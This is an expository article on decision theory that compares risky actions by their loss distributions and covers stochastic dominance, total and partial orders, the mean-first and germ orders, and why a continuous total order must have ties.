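# Comparing risky actions by their loss distributions: why no satisfactory total order covers all of them, and which classes have one

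## What does it mean to rank actions by their loss distributions?

Most actions have consequences that nobody can foresee exactly. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, often describes such an action by its *loss distribution*, the probability distribution of the loss it may cause. The loss may be a sum of money, the length of a power cut, the number of computers that a virus infects, or any other numerical quantity that the decision maker wants to keep small. Choosing between two actions then means comparing their loss distributions, and a rule for doing this is called a *stochastic order*. Some stochastic orders rank only certain pairs of distributions, while others rank every pair but have drawbacks that depend on the rule and on how varied the distributions are.

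Rass, König and Schauer (2016), in *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences*, give an example from IT risk management. A large company has had a security incident and can either publish it or keep it secret. If the company publishes, its loss depends on how the public reacts. If it keeps the incident secret, its loss depends on whether the information leaks, for instance through a whistleblower. The usual *loss function* assigns a single number L(a) to each action a. Because each action here has several possible losses, Rass and colleagues instead let L(a) be a *random variable*, a quantity whose value depends on chance. The company has to compare the random loss X = L(publish) with the random loss Y = L(keep secret).

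IT risk managers often make this comparison with the formula "risk = damage × likelihood", which amounts to comparing expected losses. Rass and colleagues object that two actions can have the same expected loss and still differ in ways that matter. Their example is a pair of normal (bell-shaped) distributions, both with mean 5, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 10. They regard the more spread-out loss as worse. This assumes a dislike of spread, which someone who cares only about the long-run average would not share. Still, the expected loss leaves out information about the distribution, and adding the variance does not recover all of it, because two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different shapes.

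### Random losses and their distributions

All of this takes the probabilities as known. Bürgin (2020), in *Distribution-Valued Games*, uses the usual terms: a decision is made *under risk* when the possible states of the world have probabilities, and *under uncertainty* when nobody assumes any. Rass and colleagues study risk in this sense, despite the word "uncertain" in their title. In practice the probabilities are usually estimates. One of their data sets comes from a simulated malware outbreak on a network of 20 nodes. In 1,000 runs with one configuration, the malware reached all 20 nodes 37 times, so the estimated probability of the worst outcome is 0.037.

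A much smaller case is enough to explain the vocabulary. Suppose that two actions, A and B, can each cause a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with these probabilities:

| Action | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.80 |

The *distribution function* F(x) is the probability that the loss is at most x. For action A it equals 0.60 at x = 1, 0.85 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 3. The *exceedance probability* is the probability that the loss is greater than x, which is 1 − F(x). For A it equals 0.40 at x = 1, 0.15 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 3. The chance of the worst loss is the exceedance probability at 2, since no loss is greater than 3. A *quantile* is the loss that corresponds to a given probability. The quantile at level p is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. For A the quantile at level 0.80 is 2, and the quantile at level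 0.90 is 3.

The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the set of values that the loss can take. Bürgin defines it as the smallest closed set that has probability one. Here it is the set of numbers 1, 2 and 3. A distribution like this one, in which separate values each have their own probability, is *discrete*. Other losses, such as a repair time, can take any value in an interval, and each exact value then usually has probability zero. Such a distribution often has a *density*, a curve for which the area above any interval is the probability that the loss falls in that interval. A distribution can also combine these two types. Some distributions fit none of these descriptions, but they seldom matter in applications.

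The *k-th moment* is the expected value of the k-th power of the loss. The first moment is the mean, which for A is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.55. The second moment of A is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 9 = 2.95. Higher powers give more weight to large losses. All moments are finite if the support is bounded, as it is here. Without a bound, some or all may be infinite.

A *mixture* is the distribution of a loss drawn from one of several distributions, chosen at random with fixed weights. If the decision maker tosses a fair coin and takes action A on heads and action B on tails, the losses 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.45, 0.425 and 0.125. Mixing averages the probabilities and not the losses, so an even mixture of a certain loss of 1 and a certain loss of 3 gives a loss of 1 or 3 with equal probability, rather than a certain loss of 2.

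Two different random losses can have the same distribution. Suppose one action gives a loss of 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails, while another gives a loss of 3 on heads and 1 on tails. The two losses are never equal, but each is 1 or 3 with equal probability. A stochastic order therefore treats the two actions as the same, which is reasonable as long as only the size of the loss matters and not the circumstances in which it occurs.

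A has the lower mean loss, 1.55 against 1.80, but B has the smaller chance of the worst loss, 0.10 against 0.15. A company that faces this choice every week and can absorb a loss of 3 each time has good reason to take A, which saves it 0.25 units on average. A company that a single loss of 3 would bankrupt has good reason to take B. Both companies reason correctly from the same probabilities, but they choose differently because they want different things from a ranking.

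### Partial orders, total preorders and total orders

Any ranking starts from a relation of the form "X is at least as good as Y". Four properties of such a relation are important in what follows:

- It is *reflexive* if every item is at least as good as itself.
- It is *transitive* if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z.
- It is *antisymmetric* if two items can each be at least as good as the other only when they are the same item.
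- It is *complete* if, for any two items, at least one is at least as good as the other.

A *preorder* is a reflexive and transitive relation. It is complete if it leaves no pair of items unranked, and antisymmetric if it never ties two different items. A complete preorder is a *total preorder*, an antisymmetric preorder is a *partial order*, and a preorder with both properties is a *total order*.

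For example, suppose a workshop offers three repairs: one costs €100 and takes three days, another costs €100 and takes five days, and an express repair costs €200 and takes one day. If one repair is at least as good as another when it costs no more and takes no longer, the ranking is a partial order. The three-day repair is better than the five-day repair, but the express repair is unranked against both. Comparing by cost alone ranks every pair, but the two €100 repairs tie although they are different, so this is a total preorder but not a total order. Comparing by cost and using the number of days only to break ties gives a total order, with the three-day repair first, the five-day repair next and the express repair last.

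Tied items and unranked items respond differently to small improvements, though they may look alike to someone who has to choose. If two items tie in a total preorder, any improvement to one, however small, makes it strictly better than the other. An unranked pair can stay unranked after such an improvement. For example, if the express repair becomes one euro cheaper, the partial order above still doesn't rank it against the three-day repair.

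Ranking loss distributions by their means gives a total preorder. A certain loss of 2 ties with an even chance of losing 1 or 3, because both have mean 2. The lecture notes *Continuous random variables* call ordering by expectation unsatisfactory because of such ties. Ties are a problem for a mathematician who wants to tell distributions apart and so needs antisymmetry, which rules them out, but a decision maker can often accept a tie and pick either action.

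Transitivity has wider support than completeness. The usual argument for it is the *money pump*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she considers an improvement. Starting with A, she pays to get C, then pays to get B, then pays to get A back. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

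No equally simple argument exists for completeness. Someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best has no need to rank the other four. More information or thought can fill some gaps in a ranking, but other gaps may never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. Completeness is more plausible for loss distributions, because every outcome is a number on the same scale, but A and B show that a common scale does not settle every comparison.

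### Continuity and independence

Two more properties concern how a ranking responds when the probabilities change. *Continuity* means that a sufficiently small change in either distribution does not alter a strict ranking of two actions. Ranking by the mean has this property when losses are 1, 2 or 3. For example, moving a probability of 0.01 from loss 1 to loss 3 raises A's mean from 1.55 to 1.57, still below B's mean of 1.80.

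A very cautious decision maker might rank actions first by their chance of a loss of 3, using the mean loss only to break ties. This rule is not continuous. A certain loss of 1 is then better than a certain loss of 2, because neither action can lead to a loss of 3 and the first has the lower mean. But adding any chance of a loss of 3 to the first action, however small, reverses the ranking.

Decision theorists often state continuity in terms of mixtures. Given a best, a middle and a worst option, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. The cautious rule fails this test too. Under that rule, a mixture of a certain loss of 1 and a certain loss of 3 is worse than a certain loss of 2 if it gives the 3 any weight. If it gives the 3 no weight, it is a certain loss of 1, which is better than a certain loss of 2. It is debatable whether such caution is unreasonable.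 Many people say they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

*Independence* means that mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose that, with probability one half, an accident will cause a loss of 3 whichever action the company takes. Then the choice between A and B matters only if the accident does not happen, and independence requires the company to choose as it would if no accident were possible. Ranking by the mean satisfies this. The means of A and B rise to 2.275 and 2.40, which halves the gap between them, but A still has the lower mean.

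People's choices do not always satisfy independence. In the *Allais paradox*, named after the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If both options are changed to pay $0 instead of $2,400 in that 66% of cases, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the $2,500 gamble. The switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way. Some decision theorists consider the switch a mistake, and others consider it a reason to doubt independence. Violating independence therefore does not by itself make a total order absurd, but anyone who proposes such an order should be able to say why the violation is acceptable.

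### Can all distributions be ordered, or only some?

Rass and colleagues claim that the full space of probability distributions cannot be ordered, but that a suitably restricted part of it can be totally ordered in a way that is useful in practice. This part contains the losses that have a known distribution with bounded support, are never below 1, and are either discrete or have a continuous density. Their proposed ranking, which later authors call the *tail order*, compares losses by their high moments.

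Neither part is clear as it stands. The claim that the full space cannot be ordered goes back to Rass (2015), who says in some places of *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* that there is no *canonical* order, meaning no obvious or natural one, and in others that there is no order at all. He argues from the normal distributions. Each is fixed by its mean and standard deviation, so ordering them amounts to ordering points in a plane, and he takes it as well known that the plane has no order. Taken literally, this is false. The workshop's last rule, cost first and then days, totally orders pairs of numbers, and it works just as well for means and standard deviations. Mathematicians have proved that no total order of the plane fits the arithmetic of complex numbers, but comparing losses does not involve that arithmetic. So if the full space "cannot be ordered", it must be because no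 total order of it has certain further properties. Candidates include continuity, independence and the requirement that smaller losses be better.

Whether the positive half is true depends on which distributions the restricted part includes. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth, 2021) proves by counterexample that it is false for the class just described. In their own correction, *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences*, Rass, König and Schauer (2022) added the condition that continuous densities be piecewise polynomial, with finitely many pieces. "Useful in practice" also needs a definite meaning. The cautious rule that compares the chance of loss 3 first ranks A against B, but it also rejects any saving in mean loss, however large, that adds one in a million to the chance of the worst loss.

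## When is one loss distribution better for every decision maker?

The two companies disagreed about A and B because they wanted different things from a ranking, but for some choices such differences don't matter. Suppose a third action, C, causes losses of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. A loss greater than 1 is more likely under C than under A (0.70 against 0.40), and so is a loss greater than 2 (0.20 against 0.15). Both companies, and anyone else who prefers small losses to large ones, should choose A over C.

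Economists and statisticians call this *stochastic dominance*. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, it was first used in 1932, but most of the theory dates from 1969 or later. For losses, the dominant action is the one with the smaller loss, although much of the statistical literature calls the larger of two quantities dominant.

### First-order dominance

A loss X *first-order dominates* a loss Y if any of these three equivalent conditions is true.

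- Exceedance condition: at every level, the exceedance probability of X is no higher than that of Y.
- Expected-value condition: for every increasing function f, the expected value of f(X) is no higher than that of f(Y), provided both exist.
- Coupling condition: there are two random losses X′ and Y′, defined together, such that X′ has the same distribution as X, Y′ has the same distribution as Y, and X′ is never greater than Y′.

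In the expected-value condition, f(x) can stand for the *disutility* of a loss x, which measures how bad the loss is for a particular decision maker. Disutility is the negative of what economists call utility. "Increasing" means only that a larger loss is never less bad. The condition therefore covers every decision maker who dislikes losses and minimises expected disutility, including a company that looks only at its average loss and one that cares only about avoiding bankruptcy.

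The exceedance condition implies the coupling condition. To prove this, let U be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let X′ be the quantile of X at level U, which is the smallest x at which the distribution function F of X is at least U. Then X′ is at most x exactly when U is at most F(x), which happens with probability F(x), so X′ has the same distribution as X. Let Y′ be the quantile of Y at the same level U, so that Y′ has the same distribution as Y. Under the exceedance condition, the distribution function of X is at least as high as that of Y everywhere. Any x at which the distribution function of Y is at least U therefore also satisfies this for X, so X′ is never greater than Y′.

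If X′ is never greater than Y′, then f(X′) is never greater than f(Y′) for any increasing f, so the expected value of f(X′) is no greater than that of f(Y′). The inequality for exceedance probabilities follows by choosing the f that equals 0 up to a level t and 1 above it, because its expected value is the exceedance probability at t.

In this construction, A's loss is 1 if U is at most 0.60, 2 if U is above 0.60 and up to 0.85, and 3 after that. C's loss is 1 up to 0.30, 2 up to 0.80, and 3 after that. A's loss is therefore never greater than C's for the same U. This coupling is used to compare the distributions and doesn't predict how the real losses will occur together, so a company that takes A may still lose 3 on a day when it would have lost only 1 with C.

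Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018), in *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order*, illustrate dominance with the heights of 20 men and 20 women. Some of the women are taller than some of the men, but when each group lines up by height, every man is taller than the woman of the same rank, so the men's heights dominate the women's. Checking this one pairing is enough, because the quantile coupling is ordered exactly when dominance holds, as *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) notes. Quantiles require outcomes on a single scale. When outcomes have several components, such as the cost and duration of a repair, the expected-value and coupling conditions are still equivalent by Volker Strassen's 1965 theorem, which *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) states for partially ordered outcomes in general.

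First-order dominance leaves two actions unranked exactly when their distribution functions cross, so that each is higher than the other somewhere. A's function is higher at 1 (0.60 against 0.30), and B's is higher at 2 (0.90 against 0.85). The chance of a loss greater than 1 is therefore 0.30 lower under A, and the chance of a loss greater than 2 is 0.05 lower under B. This makes B better for exactly those decision makers who consider the step from 2 to 3 more than six times as bad as the step from 1 to 2.

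Even a large advantage may not prevent a crossing. Del Barrio and colleagues consider two normal distributions, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean 116 and standard deviation 20. As losses, the first has both the lower mean and the smaller spread. It still does not dominate, because at the lowest 5% or so of quantile levels the more spread-out loss is smaller. (*Almost stochastic dominance* is the name for rules that tolerate small exceptions like this.)

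### Second-order dominance and risk aversion

Most decision makers who would object to that ranking are unusual. They care a great deal about making a small loss even smaller and much less about avoiding a large one. Leaving them out makes it possible to rank more pairs.

The *expected excess* over a level t is the expected value of the part of the loss above t, counting a loss below t as zero. It is the average payout of an insurance policy that covers everything above a deductible of t. A loss X *second-order dominates* a loss Y if its expected excess is no higher for every t. The expected excess over t equals the area under the exceedance curve to the right of t, so first-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but the converse is false. For example, first-order dominance does not rank a certain loss of 2 against an even chance of losing 1 or 3. The certain loss second-order dominates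 because its expected excess is never higher, and it is strictly lower at some levels, such as t = 2 (0 against 0.5).

A *risk-averse* decision maker prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same mean. Their disutility function is *convex*, meaning each further unit of loss is at least as bad as the one before. Second-order dominance means that every decision maker with an increasing and convex disutility agrees on the ranking. *On A Mixture Of Brenier and Strassen Theorems* (2018) therefore calls it the *increasing convex order*.

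The case where the only possible losses are 1, 2 and 3 shows why. Let v be the disutility added by going from a loss of 1 to a loss of 2, and let v + w be the disutility added by going from 2 to 3. The expected disutility is the disutility of a loss of 1, plus v times the expected excess over 1, plus w times the expected excess over 2. If the disutility function is increasing and convex, v and w are both nonnegative, so lowering the expected excesses cannot raise the expected disutility. The same argument works for longer lists of losses, and a limit extends it to continuous distributions.

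In 1969 Josef Hadar and William Russell, and separately Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, set out the first- and second-order rules for monetary gains. Probability has to be accumulated from the bad end of the scale, which is the low end for gains and the high end for losses. Putting losses into the formula for gains without changing their sign therefore gives a different ranking.

In *Increasing Risk* (1970), Rothschild and Stiglitz compared four definitions of what makes one distribution riskier than another with the same mean. The first is that the riskier quantity is the other plus noise that averages zero whatever the other's value. The second is that every risk averter likes it less. The third is that it has more weight in the tails, as the result of *mean-preserving spreads*, which move probability outward from the middle without changing the mean. The fourth is that it has greater variance.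 For distributions on a bounded interval, they proved that the first three definitions give the same partial order, provided that limits of sequences of spreads count as well, whereas variance gives a different one.

Part of Rothschild and Stiglitz's proof contained a mistake, although the theorem is correct. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) repaired the proof by defining a spread through changes at three points of the distribution instead of four. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) constructs the sequence of spreads directly for distributions with finitely many values. When the means differ, the noise in a dominated loss may also have a positive average, which makes the loss larger on average as well as more variable.

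Of two actions with the same mean loss, the one with lower variance is not always less risky in this sense. Suppose that one action causes a loss of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and another causes a loss of 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. Both have mean 2, and their variances are 4 and 9. A risk-averse company whose reserves cover the first unit of any loss pays an average of 1.5 beyond its reserves under the first action but only 1.0 under the second, so it has good reason to choose the second despite its higher variance. A company whose reserves cover the first four units would choose the first. Because these risk-averse companies disagree, second-order dominance does not rank the two actions.

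There is a simple test for distribution functions that cross only once. Above the crossing point, one of the two losses has the lower exceedance probabilities, and so it has the lower expected excess there too. Moving t down past the crossing point reduces this advantage, until only the difference between the means is left. The loss with the thinner upper tail therefore second-order dominates if its mean is no higher, and otherwise the pair is unranked. The normal losses with mean 5 and variances 1 and 10 pass the test, so every risk averter agrees with Rass and colleagues that the more spread-out loss is worse. A and B fail it, because B has the thinner tail but the higher mean:

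| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability at 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Exceedance probability at 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Expected excess over 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Expected excess over 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Risk aversion alone does not settle this choice. One risk averter may consider the step from 2 to 3 twice as bad as the step from 1 to 2 and take A, while another may consider it ten times as bad and take B.

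Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, obtain higher orders of dominance by repeated integration. For losses, integrating the exceedance curve from the right gives the expected excess, integrating again gives half the expected squared excess, and so on. Third-order dominance compares expected squared excesses for every t. It covers only decision makers whose convex disutility steepens at an ever-increasing rate. Each order ranks all the pairs that the previous one ranked and some new ones, but no finite order ranks A against B. At t = 2 the excess is either 0 or 1, so the expected value of any power of it is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, and A cannot dominate. When t is far below all the losses, the comparison depends on the means, and B cannot dominate either.

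### How often does dominance rank a pair?

Suppose a company has recorded n losses for each of two actions and treats each record as a distribution in which every loss has probability 1/n. If the two records are independent samples from the same continuous distribution, the probability that one first-order dominates the other is 2/(n + 1), which is about 18% for n = 10 and 2% for n = 100.

To derive this, we arrange all 2n losses in increasing order and write x or y for each, depending on which record it came from. Every arrangement of n x's and n y's is equally likely. Hodges, in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test*, draws an arrangement as a path on squared paper, with a step to the right for each x and a step up for each y. There are C(2n, n) such paths, one for each choice of which n of the 2n steps go to the right. The x-record dominates exactly when at least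 as many x's as y's have appeared at every point in the list, which means the path never rises above the diagonal. The same question arises in the *ballot problem*, where an election ends in a tie and we want the probability that a given candidate was never behind during the count.

The paths that do rise above the diagonal are easier to count. Each of them touches the line one step above it. Reflecting the part of the path before the first touch in that line swaps its steps up and its steps to the right. That part originally had one more step up than to the right, so the new path has n + 1 steps to the right and n − 1 steps up. Every path with these numbers of steps comes from exactly one of the paths that rise above the diagonal, so there are C(2n, n − 1) of them, which is n/(n + 1) of the total. The x-record therefore dominates with probability 1/(n + 1). By symmetry, the y-record dominates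 with the same probability, and the two cannot both dominate because no two values are equal.

For n = 2 the result is easy to check by hand. Of the six arrangements, xxyy and xyxy make the x-record dominant, and yyxx and yxyx make the y-record dominant. The other two, xyyx and yxxy, leave the pair unranked.

A stronger theorem, due to Kai Lai Chung and William Feller, gives the same answer. When both records are sorted, the number of ranks at which the x-value is greater than the y-value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n, and one record dominates the other when this count is 0 or n. *On Galton's Rank Order Test* (Sarkadi, 1961) proves the theorem by swapping two neighbouring stretches of the sequence so that the count falls by exactly one. Del Barrio and colleagues describe how Francis Galton used the same count in 1876, before the theorem was known, on two samples of 15 values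 that Charles Darwin had sent him. Only two ranks were out of order, which Galton took as strong evidence of a difference. If there had been no difference, two or fewer ranks would still have been out of order with probability 3/16.

Dominance is just as rare between distributions chosen at random from all those on a fixed list of losses. Fried (2019) proved in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* that two uniformly random distributions on n + 1 possible losses are ranked with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 10% for malware that can reach between 1 and 20 nodes. Under the stricter *likelihood-ratio order*, the probability is only 2/(n + 1)!. The first formula is the same as the one for two samples of size n because cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at n random points gives n + 1 pieces whose lengths form a uniformly random distribution, and the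 cut points are the values of its distribution function. Comparing two such distributions therefore amounts to comparing two sorted samples of size n.

These figures apply to actions with no systematic difference between them. Dominance is more likely when one action is much better than another. Second-order dominance also ranks more pairs, though how many more depends on the sizes of the losses as well as their order. Dominance is also hard to establish from data. Del Barrio and colleagues point out that no statistical test for showing that one distribution dominates another is more powerful than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random with a small fixed probability.

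### Dominance as unanimity

Both kinds of dominance rank distributions using a set of disutility functions. X is at least as good as Y if every function in the set gives X an expected disutility no higher than Y's. The set of all increasing functions gives first-order dominance, and the set of all increasing convex functions gives second-order dominance. A set with only one function gives a total preorder, such as the ranking by the mean. Economists call such a set a *multi-utility representation* of the ranking. As *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (2020) notes, no single function can represent an incomplete ranking, because it would give each distribution one number, and any two numbers are comparable.

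The larger the set of functions that must agree, the fewer pairs of distributions it ranks. This helps explain why dominance leaves some pairs unranked, and removing functions from the set can sometimes rank them. If the company knows only that going from a loss of 2 to a loss of 3 is at most five times as bad as going from 1 to 2, it can remove every function that violates this limit, and all the remaining functions favour A.

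The scheme covers much more than dominance. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 which rankings of distributions can be represented by expected values in this way, and *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends their result. When the possible losses form a closed and bounded interval, these rankings are exactly the preorders, complete or not, that satisfy independence and a form of continuity. Continuity here means that if each distribution in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. This condition allows a small change to undo a strict ranking. Under first-order dominance, which satisfies the condition, a certain loss of 1 is better than a certain loss of 2, but adding a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 3 to the first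 leaves the two unranked. Under the cautious rule that compares worst losses first, the same change would reverse the ranking.

### Is an incomplete ranking a defect?

Each of the two companies had a definite preference between A and B, and dominance leaves the pair unranked only because its ranking has to hold for both. This is useful to an adviser who does not know the client's attitude to risk, because it shows when the adviser has to ask. A decision maker may also be a group of people with different utility functions, an example that *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* mentions. If a company's board is divided over A and B, more information about the losses may not resolve the disagreement.

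People disagree more about whether one person's considered preferences may be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked. Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962, thought they may. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) reports that he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for ideal reasoning. The incompleteness may come from tastes, when someone cannot say how much worse a loss of 3 is than a loss of 2, or from beliefs, when someone cannot settle on exact probabilities.

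A company that has to choose between A and B can pick A without thinking it better, so its choice does not necessarily reveal a preference. If it picked A but would still hesitate after a small improvement to B, its choice was not evidence of a strict preference. The hesitation shows that it was not indifferent either, since it would then have preferred the improved B.

A more serious objection is that gaps can lead to losses over a series of choices. Suppose the company holds A and will accept any exchange for an option that is not worse. It exchanges A for B, since the two are unranked. Then someone offers it A with a fee of 0.01 added to every loss. This is also unranked against B, so the company accepts again. It now has an option that A dominates, although it could have kept A. Unlike the stamp collector with cyclic preferences, the company was never compelled to make these exchanges,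 because its ranking did not favour them. It can avoid the result by refusing any option that is worse than one it gave up earlier. It can also follow Truman Bewley, who studied gaps due to uncertain probabilities and assumed that people keep what they have unless a change is better on every estimate they take seriously. Either policy has a drawback. Under Bewley's, a company that starts with A keeps A and one that starts with B keeps B, even if both face the same risks and have the same aims.

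*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a conflict between independence and the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Suppose that two board members rate the harm of three outcomes. The first has harm 0 for one member and 4 for the other, the second 4 and 0, and the third 3 for both. An even chance of the first two has an expected harm of 2 for each member, so both prefer it to the third outcome for certain, although they do not agree that either of the first two outcomes is better than the third. This can happen only if some of the outcomes are unranked. When every outcome is a loss on one scale, first- and second-order dominance never violate the principle.

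## In what sense is a total order on all distributions impossible?

Dominance leaves A and B unranked, but other rules rank them, and some rank every pair of distributions without ties. No rule can do this and also keep every strict ranking stable when the probabilities change slightly.

### An order from a list of rational numbers

An infinite list can contain every rational number, for example one that begins 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 1/2, −1/2. With one such list fixed, we can compare two losses by finding the first number on it at which their distribution functions differ and preferring the loss whose function is higher there. A higher distribution function means a lower exceedance probability, so the rule favours small losses.

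The rule is transitive for the same reason alphabetical order is. It never ties two different distributions, because two distribution functions that agree at every rational number agree everywhere, since the value at any x is the limit of the values at rational numbers just above x. If one loss first-order dominates another, its function is nowhere lower, so it is higher at the first difference. The rule also satisfies independence, because mixing both losses with a third in the same proportion shrinks every gap between their functions by the same factor, so the first difference keeps its place and direction.

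But the list is arbitrary. A's function is higher than B's at 1 and lower at 2, so A is better if the list starts with 1, and B is better if it starts with 2. Nothing about the company or its losses favours one list over the other.

Every such list also conflicts with risk aversion in some comparisons. If the list starts with q, the rule ranks an even chance of losing q or q + 2 above a certain loss of q + 1, because only the gamble has any chance of a loss of at most q. Every risk-averse person would choose the certain loss. For losses with a finite mean, comparing expected excesses over the listed numbers avoids this conflict and still distinguishes all distributions, but the choice of list is just as arbitrary.

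### The mean-first order

Moments come in a natural sequence, so listing them requires no arbitrary choice. The *mean-first order* compares two losses by their first moments, then by their second moments if the first are equal, then by their third, and so on. The loss with the lower moment at the first difference is better.

For bounded losses this is a total order, because two bounded losses with the same moments have the same distribution. Equal moments give equal expected values for every polynomial in the loss. Polynomials approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded interval arbitrarily closely, so the expected values of all continuous functions agree too, and these determine the distribution. Bürgin and colleagues prove that for bounded positive losses some subsets of the moments are enough, such as all the even-numbered ones.

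The mean-first order satisfies independence because each moment of a mixture is the weighted average of the same moment of its parts. It also agrees with first-order and second-order dominance. If one loss distribution first-order dominates a different one, its mean is strictly lower. If it second-order dominates the other, its mean is lower or equal. When the means are equal, its second moment is strictly lower, because the difference between the second moments is twice the area between the two curves of expected excess.

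Three actions with equally likely losses show the order at work:

| Action | Possible losses | First moment | Second moment | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 33.67 | 267 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 33.67 | 243 |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 27.67 | 165 |

R is best because of its second moment, as expected, since it second-order dominates P and Q. Second-order dominance does not rank P against Q, but the mean-first order puts Q ahead because of its lower third moment.

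There is another way to describe this order. Suppose a decision maker's disutility for a loss x is exp(sx), where s is a positive number. Such a person is risk-averse, and more so the larger s is. The expected disutility of a bounded loss X is

E[exp(sX)] = 1 + s E[X] + s² E[X²]/2 + s³ E[X³]/6 + …

When s is small enough, the first term in which two losses differ outweighs all later terms combined. X is therefore better than Y in the mean-first order exactly when X has the lower expected disutility for every sufficiently small s, meaning for decision makers who are only slightly risk-averse.

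How small s has to be depends on the pair. With this disutility, the step from a loss of 2 to a loss of 3 is exp(s) times as bad as the step from 1 to 2. B is better than A only if that ratio is above 6, so A is better for every s below about 1.79. For other pairs, s has to be much smaller. Compare a certain loss of 2 with an action that causes a loss of 1,999 with probability 0.001 and otherwise no loss. The second action has a mean loss of 1.999, so it ranks first in the mean-first order, where a lower mean outweighs any amount of tail risk, however small the difference in means. But its expected disutility is lower only if s is below about 0.0000005, and anyone noticeably more risk-averse than that would choose the certain loss.

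Probability theory has a close relative of this order, the *germ order*. Hutchcroft (2020) introduced it in *Transience and recurrence of sets for branching random walk via non-standard stochastic orders* to study particles that multiply at random while wandering over a network. In this order, a quantity X is at most as large as Y if E[t^X] is at least E[t^Y] for every t just below 1. He proved that if the particles visit a set of places infinitely often under one offspring distribution, they also do so under any distribution higher in the order, provided both distributions average more than one offspring per particle. *Results on branching random walks and rumor processes via germ order* (2025) extends the order to processes that need a generating function of several variables.

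Substituting t = exp(−s) gives the same series as before, but with alternating signs. The germ order therefore compares first moments, then second moments with the sign reversed, then third moments, and so on. Hutchcroft warns that when two quantities have equal means, the one with the larger second moment is smaller in this order. This suits gains, for which more spread is worse, but if we applied the order directly to losses, it would favour the more variable of two losses with the same mean. We can fix this by choosing a number M that neither loss can exceed and comparing the gains M − X and M − Y. The loss X is better in the mean-first order exactly when M − X is larger in the germ order.

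### Why continuity forces ties

Both of these total orders lack continuity. In the mean-first order, a certain loss of 2 is better than an even chance of losing 1 or 3, because the means are equal and the certain loss has the lower second moment (4 rather than 5). If the chance of losing 3 falls from 0.500 to 0.499 and the chance of losing 1 rises to 0.501, the gamble's mean falls to 1.998 and the gamble becomes better.

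No total order avoids such reversals. The distributions over the losses 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle. Its corners are the three certain losses, each edge contains the mixtures of two of them, and its interior contains the distributions that give all three losses positive probability. Suppose a continuous and complete ranking puts a certain loss of 1 first, a certain loss of 2 next and a certain loss of 3 last. As probability moves gradually from the loss of 1 to the loss of 3, along the edge joining those two corners, the mixture goes from better than a certain loss of 2 to worse than it.

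Let p be the chance of a loss of 3 below which the mixture is better than a certain loss of 2. If the mixture at p were also better, then by continuity mixtures with a slightly higher chance would be better too. If it were worse, mixtures with a slightly lower chance would be worse too. Both contradict the definition of p, so the mixture at p ties with a certain loss of 2, although the two distributions differ. If distributions are ranked by their mean, p is 0.5.

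The conclusion holds even for rankings that do not favour small losses. Suppose a ranking of the triangle is complete, continuous and free of ties, and take any distribution Z that has something better than it and something worse. At most two distributions, the best and the worst, fail this condition. Every other distribution in the triangle is either better or worse than Z, and by continuity each has a small neighbourhood of distributions that all compare with Z in the same way. A triangle without one point is still *connected*, meaning that a path leads from any remaining point to any other, going round Z if necessary. On a path from a better distribution to a worse one, the ranking against Z would have to change somewhere, and the argument about p rules that out.

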